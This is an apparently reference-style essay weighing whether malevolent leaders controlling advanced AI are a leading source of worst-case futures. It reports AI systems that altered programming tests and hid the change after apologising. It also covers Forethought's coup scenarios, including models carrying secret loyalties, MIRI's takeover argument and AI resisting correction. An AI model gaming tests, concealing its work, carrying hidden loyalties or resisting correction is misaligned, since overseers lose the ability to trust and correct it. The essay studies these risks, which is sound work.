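# Are malevolent leaders controlling advanced AI a leading source of worst-case outcomes?

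## The claim, and what would have to be true

Some researchers who study the long-term future worry that cruel, callous or power-obsessed people, of the kind who have ruled as dictators, could end up controlling advanced artificial intelligence. The question is whether control by such people is a leading source of the worst futures humanity could face. Other possible sources include an ordinarily ambitious person who seizes control and rules badly, competition between companies or states that leads to a disaster nobody chose, and AI that escapes human control and pursues its own ends.

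The claim in its present form goes back to *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), an essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann. They published it on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good.

### Malevolence, control and alignment

Malevolence here means strongly elevated levels of the dark tetrad, four traits that psychologists study together. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, with little regard for morality. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance and a constant need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt. Sadism is pleasure in other people's pain. People who score high on one trait tend to score high on the others, so some psychologists infer a common factor behind them,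 much as they infer general intelligence from scores on different kinds of test.

Malevolence in this sense is a matter of degree, not a diagnosis. Althaus and Baumann note that many people flatter their superiors or enjoy a political opponent's mishap, but reserve the word for the few who would enjoy watching torture or would kill a former friend to consolidate power. The later essay *What is malevolence?* defines it more broadly as "a tendency to disvalue (or to fail to value) others' well-being", which includes indifference. The difference matters here because a ruler who does not care about people could use the same power very differently from one who wants them to suffer. The narrower sense applies below.

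The controller is the person, group or AI whose goals decide how the most capable AI is used. A human can be the controller only if the AI does roughly what that human wants, a property usually called intent alignment. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano counted an AI as aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this as a statement about motive only, so an aligned AI can still misunderstand an instruction or lack the knowledge to carry it out, just as a loyal human assistant can. The definition also doesn't require the operator to want anything good. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano contrasted an aligned AI with one working at cross purposes to humanity. Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

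### The argument of 2020

Althaus and Baumann begin by observing that malevolent people often rise to power. Their examples include Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Mussolini, Saddam Hussein, Kim Il-sung, Ceaușescu and Pol Pot. They also suggest, more tentatively, that people with dark traits may be overrepresented in senior positions in business, politics and the armed forces. This could happen for two reasons. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people want power and fame more than most people do, so they are more likely to seek them. And where institutions have broken down, people willing to betray or murder their rivals have an advantage over those who hesitate.

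Hitler, Mao and Stalin took a direct part in several of the greatest atrocities in history, including the Holocaust, the Great Leap Forward and the Great Terror, and their cruelty was sometimes personal. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing particular victims. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film of the executions of the men who had plotted to kill him in 1944, and had it shown again and again.

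Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they doubt how reliable it is. Historians and journalists who write about a leader after a catastrophe look for signs of cruelty and find them, but they may overlook the same traits in a leader whose rule went well. A dead dictator's personality is also hard to assess. And something else may have been the main cause, such as political instability or ideological fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a readiness to use any means, including violence. Althaus and Baumann write that fanatical ideologies have "plausibly had a much bigger impact on history" than the personalities of individuals.

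They go on to stress personality partly because so many people already work against dangerous ideologies and for political stability that one more person adds little there. That is a reason to work on malevolence, but it has no bearing on how much of the danger malevolence accounts for. Their other reasons do bear on it. People with dark traits are more drawn to violent and extreme ideologies. Ideologies also leave room for interpretation. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's Marxism-Leninism and did far less harm. Some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Juan Carlos I in Spain, used their position comparatively well. Finally, psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, and if it helps to cause small atrocities, it presumably plays some part in large ones.

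These comparisons are only suggestive. Khrushchev inherited a different country from the one Stalin had fought for, and a party leadership that had lived through the purges and did not want more. The analogy with murder is also flawed, since a murderer can act alone while a genocide needs thousands of participants, most of whom may be psychologically ordinary. The argument does support Althaus and Baumann's modest conclusion that a leader's personality can make a substantial difference, at least in an autocracy.

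From the record of the past they move to the long-term future. A malevolent leader, they conjecture, would make several dangerous developments more likely:

- great power war, including nuclear war and arms races over AI;
- reckless decisions in crises like the Cuban one of 1962;
- the spread of extremist ideologies;
- corruption, censorship and the decay of public institutions;
- a global totalitarian regime, which could end in lock-in, a state in which nobody can any longer displace one set of values or rulers.

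Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for these links "fairly weak" and describe themselves as only somewhat confident in them. For example, to support the claim that malevolent people are readier to make threats, they cite a survey of how employees get their way at work and a study of convicted offenders, many of them guilty of robbery or extortion. Neither group closely resembles heads of state. A more relevant study found that American presidents who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force. Even where a leader plainly did great damage, the lasting effect is uncertain, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Althaus and Baumann mention that the Second World War led to the founding of the United Nations and may have made the following decades more stable.

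They hold that the most extreme risks would "arguably" come from malevolent people with access to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They sketch four ways this could happen. A reckless leader of an AI project might ignore warning signs and skip precautions, and so produce misaligned AI. A leader who makes threats easily and dislikes compromise might turn a conflict between powerful parties into a catastrophe, and AI systems might adopt the same habits. A sadist might use advanced technology to create suffering on a scale never before possible. And a malevolent person, or the inner circle of an autocratic state, might gain lasting control of the whole Earth.

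They illustrate the last case by imagining Hitler or Stalin with an obedient general-purpose AI and mind uploading, a hypothetical technique for copying a person's mind onto a computer. Today even an absolute ruler depends on other people and eventually dies, but a dictator with these technologies would not need other people and could live indefinitely. Such permanent rule would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. It would also be a suffering risk, or s-risk, meaning a risk of suffering on a far larger scale than any so far, because nobody could restrain the dictator's cruelty.

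The reckless leader does damage because alignment fails, while the immortal dictator needs alignment to succeed. The dictator must also control the leading AI system, defeat every rival or force them to submit, and find some way to stay in power permanently. A reader can therefore accept that malevolent leaders make an accident with AI more likely and still think the permanent dictatorship far-fetched.

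Much of the 2020 argument is that malevolence worsens other dangers. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short reference entry, treats malevolence as "a risk factor rather than as a distinct kind of risk". Althaus and Baumann would not object much, since they write that many wars and atrocities would happen without malevolent leaders, and they attribute many of the world's biggest problems mostly to incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures of coordination.

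### Proposals, and how urgent others think them

The remedy Althaus and Baumann discuss at most length is a test for malevolence that a clever subject cannot game. Existing tests are mostly questionnaires and interviews, which a strategic liar can pass. People who have been diagnosed are also an unrepresentative sample, because malevolent people with good self-control seldom end up in prison or therapy. Althaus and Baumann consider reports from former colleagues, background checks and, in the longer term, brain scans that would detect pleasure at the sight of pain. Governments and companies could then screen candidates for the highest positions, much as they now screen for security clearances. AI developers would take the same care in choosing the people whose feedback trains powerful systems, and in designing training environments that do not reward the systems for ruthless behaviour. Althaus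 and Baumann also discuss genetic selection against dark traits, but think it is too early to advocate it publicly.

They admit that all this could go wrong. A government might brand its opponents as psychopaths. Screening might unfairly discriminate against people for traits they cannot change. Genetic selection against "antisocial tendencies" could become selection against independence of mind, which would help a totalitarian state. Every test also makes errors, and these are a more serious problem when the trait is rare. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 18 malevolent candidates and 49 harmless ones.

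Others have taken up the idea with moderate enthusiasm. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, currently rates work on the problem as "Sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* is what the organisation calls an exploratory profile, and the reason it gives for the rating is that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in this area than in its top priorities. It also regards the size of the problem, relative to others, as unclear. (The EA Forum entry carries an older and more favourable label, "potential highest priority area".)

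*Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours had placed a related problem, AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of its list. The category includes AI-enabled coups, in which advanced AI enables one person or a small group to seize power. The site's menu now lists extreme power concentration among the core problems and s-risks among the emerging priorities, with malevolent actors in neither group. These rankings reflect where an additional person could do the most good, so they are poor evidence about how dangerous malevolent leaders are. They do show a shift of attention from who holds power to how concentrated it is.

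### Two readings of “worst-case”

A worst-case outcome can mean one that destroys the value of the future or one that contains extreme suffering. A permanent sadistic dictatorship would do both, but many outcomes would do only one. If a misaligned AI killed everyone quickly and then did nothing that any being could feel, nearly all the value of the future would be lost, with little suffering afterwards. Conversely, a civilisation might flourish in most respects while running vast numbers of computer simulations whose inhabitants were in agony.

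Sources differ on how to classify these dangers. The Foundational Research Institute's talk *S-risks* (2017) presents s-risks as the worst kind of existential risk. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, treats astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value as separate dangers, partly because a measure that reduces one may increase another. Treating them separately is safer for the question about malevolent leaders.

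In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) defines an s-risk as requiring suffering several orders of magnitude beyond what exists today, so even factory farming does not qualify. Baumann distinguishes two ways powerful agents could cause suffering on that scale. Agential harm is harm that someone inflicts on purpose, from cruelty or vengeance or as a threat. Incidental harm is a side effect of pursuing something else, as when farmers keep animals in misery because that is the cheapest way to produce meat. Baumann considers malevolence in powerful people a key factor that makes agential s-risks worse. It is much less central to incidental ones, which need only indifference or an unwillingness to pay for a kinder method.

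The answer to the main question may therefore depend on whether "worst-case" refers to lost value or to suffering. If the concern is lost value, a sadist in control is not distinctively bad, because extinction, a bleak but painless dictatorship and a universe full of worthless machinery can all lose nearly everything too. The possible controllers then differ mostly in how likely each is to gain control. Motive matters far more if the concern is suffering. The essay *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* relies on a similar contrast between flaws such as ordinary selfishness, which leave the future less good than it could be, and malevolence or fanaticism, which might steer it towards astronomical suffering.

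### A test for comparing controllers

To compare malevolent people with the alternatives, it helps to break the claim into parts. The following product is a device of this reference and not a formula from the literature:

**contribution of a controller type = probability that it gains control × probability that its wishes then decide the outcome × severity of that outcome**

The middle term covers everything that could stop a controller from determining the outcome, including an AI that refuses or fails to obey, rivals who overthrow the controller, and competition so fierce that no one's wishes have much effect. For malevolent people to be a leading source of worst-case outcomes, the product of the three terms must be large for them compared with other types of people. Showing that the outcome would be severe is not enough, because severity is only one of the terms.

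The two readings can rank the same risks differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a malevolent person has a 2% chance of gaining control and then a 50% chance of deciding the outcome, while for misaligned AI the figures are 10% and 90%. The overall probabilities are 1% and 9%. If each outcome destroys all of the future's value, misaligned AI contributes nine times as much expected loss. But if severity means suffering, and the malevolent ruler would cause 100 times as much of it as the AI, the ruler contributes about eleven times as much expected suffering. With these probabilities, the ruler contributes more whenever the ruler's outcome is more than nine times worse, so the ranking depends on a ratio that nobody has measured.

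The terms depend on how broadly we define each type of controller. A loose definition of malevolence includes more potential controllers, which raises the probability of control, but many of them are merely selfish, which lowers the average severity. It would be a mistake to count mildly narcissistic executives as malevolent and then assume they would all be as cruel as Stalin. The product also leaves out part of what Althaus and Baumann worry about. When a reckless leader's project produces an AI that nobody controls, the AI counts as the controller and the outcome is attributed to it, even though the leader's character helped cause that outcome.

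## Who is likely to gain control

A malevolent person could gain control of advanced AI by rising through a company or government, staging a coup, ruling an authoritarian state that obtains the best systems, or belonging to a small group that steals a powerful model. Dark traits may help a lot on some of these routes and hardly at all on others.

### Dark traits and the rise to leadership

Psychologists distinguish leadership emergence (whether someone becomes a leader) from leadership effectiveness (how well that person then does the job). *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) pooled 92 independent samples and found that psychopathic tendencies had a weak positive correlation with emergence and a weak negative one with effectiveness. Men with these tendencies were slightly more likely than other men to become leaders, and slightly more effective. Women with these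 tendencies were about as likely as other women to become leaders, but less effective.

The three researchers measured leaders' effectiveness by combining ratings from supervisors, colleagues and subordinates with the leaders' own reports, according to Iowa State University (2018), where one of them worked. The psychopathic traits they studied were subclinical, meaning too mild for a clinician to notice. They set out to check headlines like "1 in 5 CEOs is a psychopath" and found no evidence for them. But in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they also wrote that organisations fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies when choosing leaders.

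Even a weak correlation between the trait and the propensity to lead can matter at the very top. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 and both follow a bell curve. About 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the average on the trait. That share would rise to about 4% among the 1% with the highest propensity to lead, and to about 6.5% among the top one in a million. Extreme scorers would hold nearly three times their population share of the most powerful positions, though other people would still hold more than nine in ten. The calculation assumes a straight-line relationship all the way up, which is doubtful because Landay and colleagues found small but consistent curves in the relationships they studied.

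Results for the other traits are mixed. The meta-analysis *Narcissism and Leadership* links narcissism to becoming a leader but not to leading well, and attributes the link to extraversion. *Predicting Leader Emergence with Bright and Dark Traits* reports that leaders were less Machiavellian than other people. Once the analysis allowed for overlap between traits, only extraversion, openness and dominance predicted who led.

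Dark traits also seem to be a handicap at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 people and found poorer job performance among those higher in Machiavellianism and psychopathy. A newer meta-analysis, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance*, also links psychopathic traits to weaker performance, less help for colleagues and more harmful behaviour at work. People with these traits can still have successful careers, but the findings count against the idea that ruthlessness is a general advantage.

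Much of the research on psychopathy relies on prisoners, which makes dark traits look more self-defeating than they may be in people with enough self-control to stay out of prison. Prevalence estimates also depend on the test used. *What is malevolence?* cites a meta-analysis of 11,497 adults that put the prevalence of psychopathy in the general population at 4.5%. When researchers used a checklist that weights criminal behaviour heavily, the figure was 1.2%. The margins of error overlap, but such a checklist will tend to miss callous people who have never been convicted. In certain professional groups, including managers and executives, the estimate was 12.9%.

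Politicians seldom take personality tests, but some candidates for German state parliaments answered a six-item questionnaire on the common factor behind dark personality traits. They scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. However, students are an odd comparison group, and findings about state parliament candidates may not apply to dictators.

Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, studied people closer to those of interest here. They asked more than 1,800 scholars to rate 157 candidates in 81 elections held between 2016 and 2019. They compared 14 successful right-wing politicians who had a reputation for autocratic tendencies with the other 143 candidates. On a scale from 0 to 4, the 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy and the others 2.15. The gaps for narcissism and Machiavellianism were somewhat smaller. Nai and Toros report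 an effect size of d = 0.67 for psychopathy, or two thirds of a standard deviation, but that figure matches a formula for groups of equal size. With groups of 14 and 143, their test statistic implies a gap of nearly 1.2 standard deviations. The psychopathy gap shrank but did not vanish when they compared the 14 only with other right-wing politicians.

The difference is large but hard to interpret. On average, only about six experts rated each candidate, with two questions per trait, and few of them can have known the politician personally. They inferred callousness from public conduct, such as threats against opponents and the press, and the same conduct had earned these politicians their reputation as autocrats, so the study partly measures the same thing twice. The experts also leaned slightly to the left, while all 14 autocrats were on the right. Everyone in the comparison was already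 a leading politician, so the result helps show which politicians behave autocratically but is little evidence of whether dark traits help anyone reach the top.

### Coups with the help of AI

A person who cannot rise to supreme power by ordinary means might seize it. Until now this has required many helpers. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. The plotters capture a radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the army supports them, and rely on everyone else's silence to make the announcement believable. A tenth of the army may be enough if the others never find out that most of them would rather resist. In an executive coup, which is slower, an elected head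 of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check remains, as happened in Venezuela.

Soldiers and officials can refuse to take part in either kind. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

One way to gain control is to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. This can happen without any government intending a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots would then obey illegal orders from the head of state.

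AI systems could also have secret loyalties. If an AI company's researchers are obedient AI systems, the head of the company could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until models with the same loyalty were running weapons and ministries. Davidson told Filan that 10% of the models might be enough to seize power if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis.

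The remaining possibility is that a handful of people have exclusive, unrestricted access to the best AI system because their company or government project is far ahead of all others. They could have it plan strategy, design weapons in secret or hack into the army's robots. Exclusive access would also make it easier to give AI systems secret loyalties, because nobody else would have the expertise to find them.

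Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials best placed to attempt to seize control using advanced AI. Its scenarios depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts, which its report stressed did not yet exist. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which is very good at hacking, has already reduced the number of people a group would need to cause targeted disruption. Anthropic responded by giving the model to the defenders of critical systems before others could use it. That is sensible, but it means a private company decides who gets a capability that may rival a state's.

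The main safeguards target the three mechanisms. Developers would train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, have independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several institutions so that none has a monopoly. Their security would have to hold even against their own top executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to take over the country. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might dismantle many of these protections on the way to a coup. It still expects them to help, partly because leaders may not think of seizing power until they see a clear opportunity.

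That last point suggests that a coup of this kind depends little on character. The plotter doesn't have to be cruel, or even unusually ambitious for someone who runs a company or a country. In one scenario, the head of a national AI project takes over because he fears what the Pentagon would do with his invention, and he has clearly convinced himself that he is preventing something worse.

Althaus and his co-authors largely accept this in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They think fanatical and malevolent people may be only "somewhat more likely to attempt coups", and that AI could widen the range of people who plot them by making bloodless takeovers possible. But they argue that rule by a flawed but ordinary usurper would have enormously different results, because such a person would probably keep some humility and concern for others. They also expect fanatics to be better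 at violent takeovers because they are more dedicated and less squeamish, and point out that most fanatical rulers, including Lenin and Mao, came to power through coups or revolutions. That history is weaker evidence than it may seem, because most people who take power by force may not be fanatics.

A hypothetical example shows how much the argument then depends on severity. Suppose 5% of the people in a position to stage a coup are malevolent, and each of them is twice as likely to try as anyone else. They would make slightly under 10% of attempts. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, malevolent plotters would cause half of the expected harm only if their coups were about nine and a half times as harmful as other people's.

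### A board that tried to remove a chief executive

If company heads are among the people best placed to seize power, it matters whether anyone can stop them. The best-known test was at OpenAI, where a non-profit's board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

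The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and reported in March 2024. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new directors expressed full confidence in him.

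More of the old board's case came out in October 2025, when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He confirmed that he wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of playing executives off against each other. He also acknowledged that much of the material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. After the dismissal, Sutskever had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return.

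Outsiders cannot settle who was right, and the dispute doesn't justify conclusions about anyone's personality, but it is more informative about checks on leaders. The board used its legal power to remove the chief executive, but the decision lasted less than a week because the employees and the main investor had more real power than the directors. The employees were decisive, whether one regards the outcome as a healthy correction or a failure of oversight. In a company where AI systems did most of the work, staff could not use the threat of walking out to bring back a leader or remove one.

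### Authoritarian states

Many people in AI policy worry less about coups in democracies than about governments that are already authoritarian. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligent AI would give whoever got it first a decisive military advantage, perhaps even if their lead was only a year or two. A dictator with such a lead could dominate other countries and use AI surveillance and robot police to suppress all dissent at home. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and guard its AI secrets far better. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI capabilities with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He also worries about democracies with advanced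 AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own.

Both men have an interest in the matter, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund that bets on AI. More importantly, their argument is about regimes, and would hold even if the ruler were fairly decent. It becomes an argument about malevolence only if autocracies also tend to put malevolent people in charge. *What is malevolence?* offers some support for this, suggesting that some environments, such as the leadership of North Korea, may select so strongly for dark traits that their rarity in the population barely matters. Survey evidence is less direct. *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people in less democratic countries reported more dark traits. However,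 the study covered residents rather than rulers, and harsh government might cause such traits as well as result from them.

The regimes that look worst are poorly placed to gain control of advanced AI. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts three authoritarian states as clearly under fanatical rule: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output, and according to the essay it is next to impossible for such regimes to catch up in AI. The essay describes China as authoritarian but pragmatic, and much less fanatical than it was under Mao. American export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips, but its growing AI capabilities could still erode the American lead, according to the essay.

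A regime that cannot build the best AI might steal it. Soviet spies obtained detailed designs for the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project despite strict security. A trained AI model is a computer file that a thief can copy, and Althaus and his co-authors consider AI companies unprepared for attacks by the most capable states. But theft would only narrow the gap. The thief would still need a great many chips to run millions of copies of the model, and would soon fall behind again if the original developer kept improving its version.

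The small economic weight of fanatical regimes is less reassuring for two further reasons. First, democracies lead in AI largely because of the United States, so their lead would offer little protection if the United States ceased to be a democracy, for example through a coup. Second, a regime may not need to control the whole world to cause enormous harm. Althaus and his co-authors think it plausible that several powers will survive the arrival of advanced AI, each strong enough to deter the others, as North Korea deters much richer countries with nuclear weapons. A fanatical state could then keep its own territory indefinitely, and if the future is very large, even a state that controls a small share of it might have an enormous number of victims.

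### Small groups

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. They are rare, but even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. They can do little as long as destruction requires the resources of a state, but their number would matter a great deal if advanced AI enabled a few people to make a devastating biological weapon.

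Émile Torres, who has written about such "agential risks" since 2016, distinguishes several types of agent. Apocalyptic believers expect the world to end and want to help it along. Some radical environmentalists regard humanity as a disease of the planet. Others may conclude that ending all life would be a kindness because it would end suffering. Some people with private grudges, like some school shooters, would kill everyone if they could. These motives have little in common, and only some of them have much to do with dark traits, since a person who wants to end all suffering might score low on every such trait.

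The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a final war, and the sect had trained scientists and plenty of money. It tried and failed to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. With a capable AI system to correct its technical mistakes, the sect might have killed many more.

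Aum also wanted to rule, but failed completely. It put up 25 candidates for parliament in 1990 and none won a seat. Police arrested Asahara within two months of the attack on the underground. A group that releases a deadly pathogen needs to succeed only once and doesn't have to survive the consequences, whereas lasting control requires holding territory, data centres and power supplies against any government that wants them back. Stealing an AI model would not give a group any of these. Outsiders like Aum could therefore help cause extinction, but they are unlikely to establish a permanent tyranny. A small group of insiders who already run a leading AI project would have a much better chance.

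## Whether AI would obey a tyrant and keep them in power

If a cruel ruler gains control of the leading AI project, their character matters only to the extent that the AI carries out their wishes and nobody removes them from power.

### If nobody can steer a superintelligence

Some researchers think the AI would obey no one. *The Problem* (2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the control of smarter-than-human AI for two decades and now wants governments to halt its development. MIRI predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, would kill everyone. It expects the same result whether a company or an army builds the system, and whether this happens in a democracy or a dictatorship. Most powerful technologies give their owner an advantage, but MIRI argues that ASI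 would control its owner instead.

According to MIRI, developers don't write goals into an AI but adjust an enormous quantity of numbers until it behaves well in training, without understanding what the numbers have come to represent. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour while the system is weak. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for having offspring but left them with a taste for sweet and fatty food, a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI considers getting any chosen goal into the system a more fundamental problem than choosing a safe one. On this view, a tyrant's goals would be no easier to install than a benevolent person's. The AI would pursue some unintended goal, take the resources it needed, and kill the tyrant along with everyone else.

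MIRI says trial and error would not help, because an AI's behavior when it has no chance of taking over is weak evidence of what it would do if it had one. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. That leaves less than 10% for all other futures, including any in which a human ruler decides the outcome.

The argument rests on the premise that people cannot control such systems. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that his argument puts a lot of weight on people having "very little ability to keep a leash on" sufficiently smart AIs. The premise applies only to present methods. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, predicts that everyone will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds such a system with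 something like current techniques, according to the passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that alignment is not impossible in principle, and that people could probably manage it with a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

Many AI researchers accept that the danger is serious but reject the premise that nobody can currently solve alignment. In the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), the host, Jon Bateman, told Soares that he was in a minority in holding this view. Soares replied that his critics often give a 25% chance of disaster, and that nobody would keep a bridge open at those odds. That is a good argument for stopping, but it does not show that it is unimportant who controls the AI, because a 25% chance of disaster leaves a 75% chance of a future in which the ruler's character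 might matter a great deal. A reviewer for Lawfare also thinks the book does not settle how difficult alignment is.

The evidence from existing systems is ambiguous. Soares cited AI systems that altered the tests for a programming problem instead of solving it. When users complained, some apologised, then did it again and concealed the change. He also cited chatbots that encouraged users' delusions, although the same chatbots could say, when asked, that this was wrong. Mounk suggested a less alarming explanation, that companies had trained the chatbots both to please users and to obey safety rules, and these aims conflicted. Soares thought the chatbots' answers did not look like a compromise between two aims. If Mounk is right, wanting only obedience might make a tyrant's task easier than a company's, because there would be fewer aims to reconcile, but it would not help if Soares is right.

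MIRI's argument also has little bearing on AI that falls short of superintelligence. A dictator could run a police state for years with systems that follow orders most of the time, before anyone built something uncontrollable. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) drew the same distinction. If AI moves slowly from below human ability to above it, and people can adjust it along the way, the main worry is who controls it, but it may be too late to worry about that if AI leaps ahead suddenly.

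### An obedient AI in the wrong hands

Solving alignment would remove MIRI's objection and give the tyrant an AI that reliably obeys. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a trade-off between the risk that a misaligned AI might disempower humanity and the risk that an aligned one might help its operators do so. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more pessimistic about alignment research. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, and that much alignment work brings that power closer.

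How bad the trade-off is depends on what developers align the AI with. The simplest target is whatever the operator wants at the moment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static alignment, where the AI's goals match the operator's at one point in time, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as the operator's goals change. Dynamic alignment suits a tyrant well, since plans change and new enemies appear. Safety researchers often want a similar property called corrigibility, which means that people can correct an AI from outside. But anyone who displaces the operators of a corrigible AI can redirect it. Static alignment is less convenient for a ruler but could be worse for the ruler's victims, because an AI that had taken on a fanatic's goals during a purge might keep pursuing them after the fanatic relented or died.

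A more ambitious approach is to have the AI pursue what its operator would want after learning more and thinking longer, in the hope that even a cruel person would then choose something better. This might work for someone whose cruelty depends on false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theory about a minority. But *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics may endorse the same values on reflection. They regard doubt as evil, so they are also likely to reject the procedure and try to lock in their current values. Sadists are a harder case still, because enjoying other people's pain need not involve any factual mistake. Somebody also has to decide what counts as better reflection, and if the ruler does, the procedure may only make the ruler's existing values more consistent.

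The remaining option is to give the AI fixed principles that override its operator's wishes. Developers already do this to some extent. In constitutional AI, for example, a language model provides the feedback that trains another model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that GPT-4 resisted giving harmful answers even when its designers asked for them. They expect that a highly capable AI with a firm goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed, for the same reason that a hostile one would be hard to stop. An army of such systems would refuse to fire on protesters, and its generals could not persuade it to.

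Principles that would lead an AI to refuse a tyrant are hard to keep in place. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that a small amount of further training can undo the safety training of current models. An ordinary user has to find a way past the safeguards, but a ruler who controls the developers can order them to retrain the model. Developers who would never willingly build such a system may comply if a government threatens them. The training techniques can serve good or bad ends. The paper that introduced constitutional AI acknowledges that its method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

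Whether an AI's principles would restrain a tyrant also depends on who chooses them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that, in theory, misuse would cease to be a problem if AI served the interests of every being whose interests matter morally. In practice, a company or government would have to write the principles. A rule against obeying illegal orders would offer little protection under a dictator, because nearly every dictatorship has laws that make its orders legal. Principles would help most if people outside the ruler's control had chosen them beforehand and the AI resisted later attempts to replace them. Yet resistance to being changed is one of the properties MIRI fears most, and it might leave developers unable to correct their own mistakes.

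Refusal training could therefore stop an outsider who borrows a model, or an official who exceeds their authority, but it offers much less protection against someone who controls the training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about social measures that reduce both dangers, such as less competitive pressure between developers and independent risk assessments before release. They argue that such measures affect misuse more than a sudden takeover by AI, because a dictator still depends on access, resources and other people's failure to intervene.

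### How long could the regime last?

Even a tyrant with obedient AI would have to remain in power. A totalitarian regime goes beyond ordinary dictatorship by imposing one ideology, mobilising the masses and eliminating almost all private life. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why such regimes had ended. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. In the Soviet Union and China, totalitarian rule ended because Stalin and Mao died and their successors gradually abandoned the system, rather than through popular revolt. Caplan thought the leaders' loss of faith was important and came partly from seeing that freer countries were doing better.

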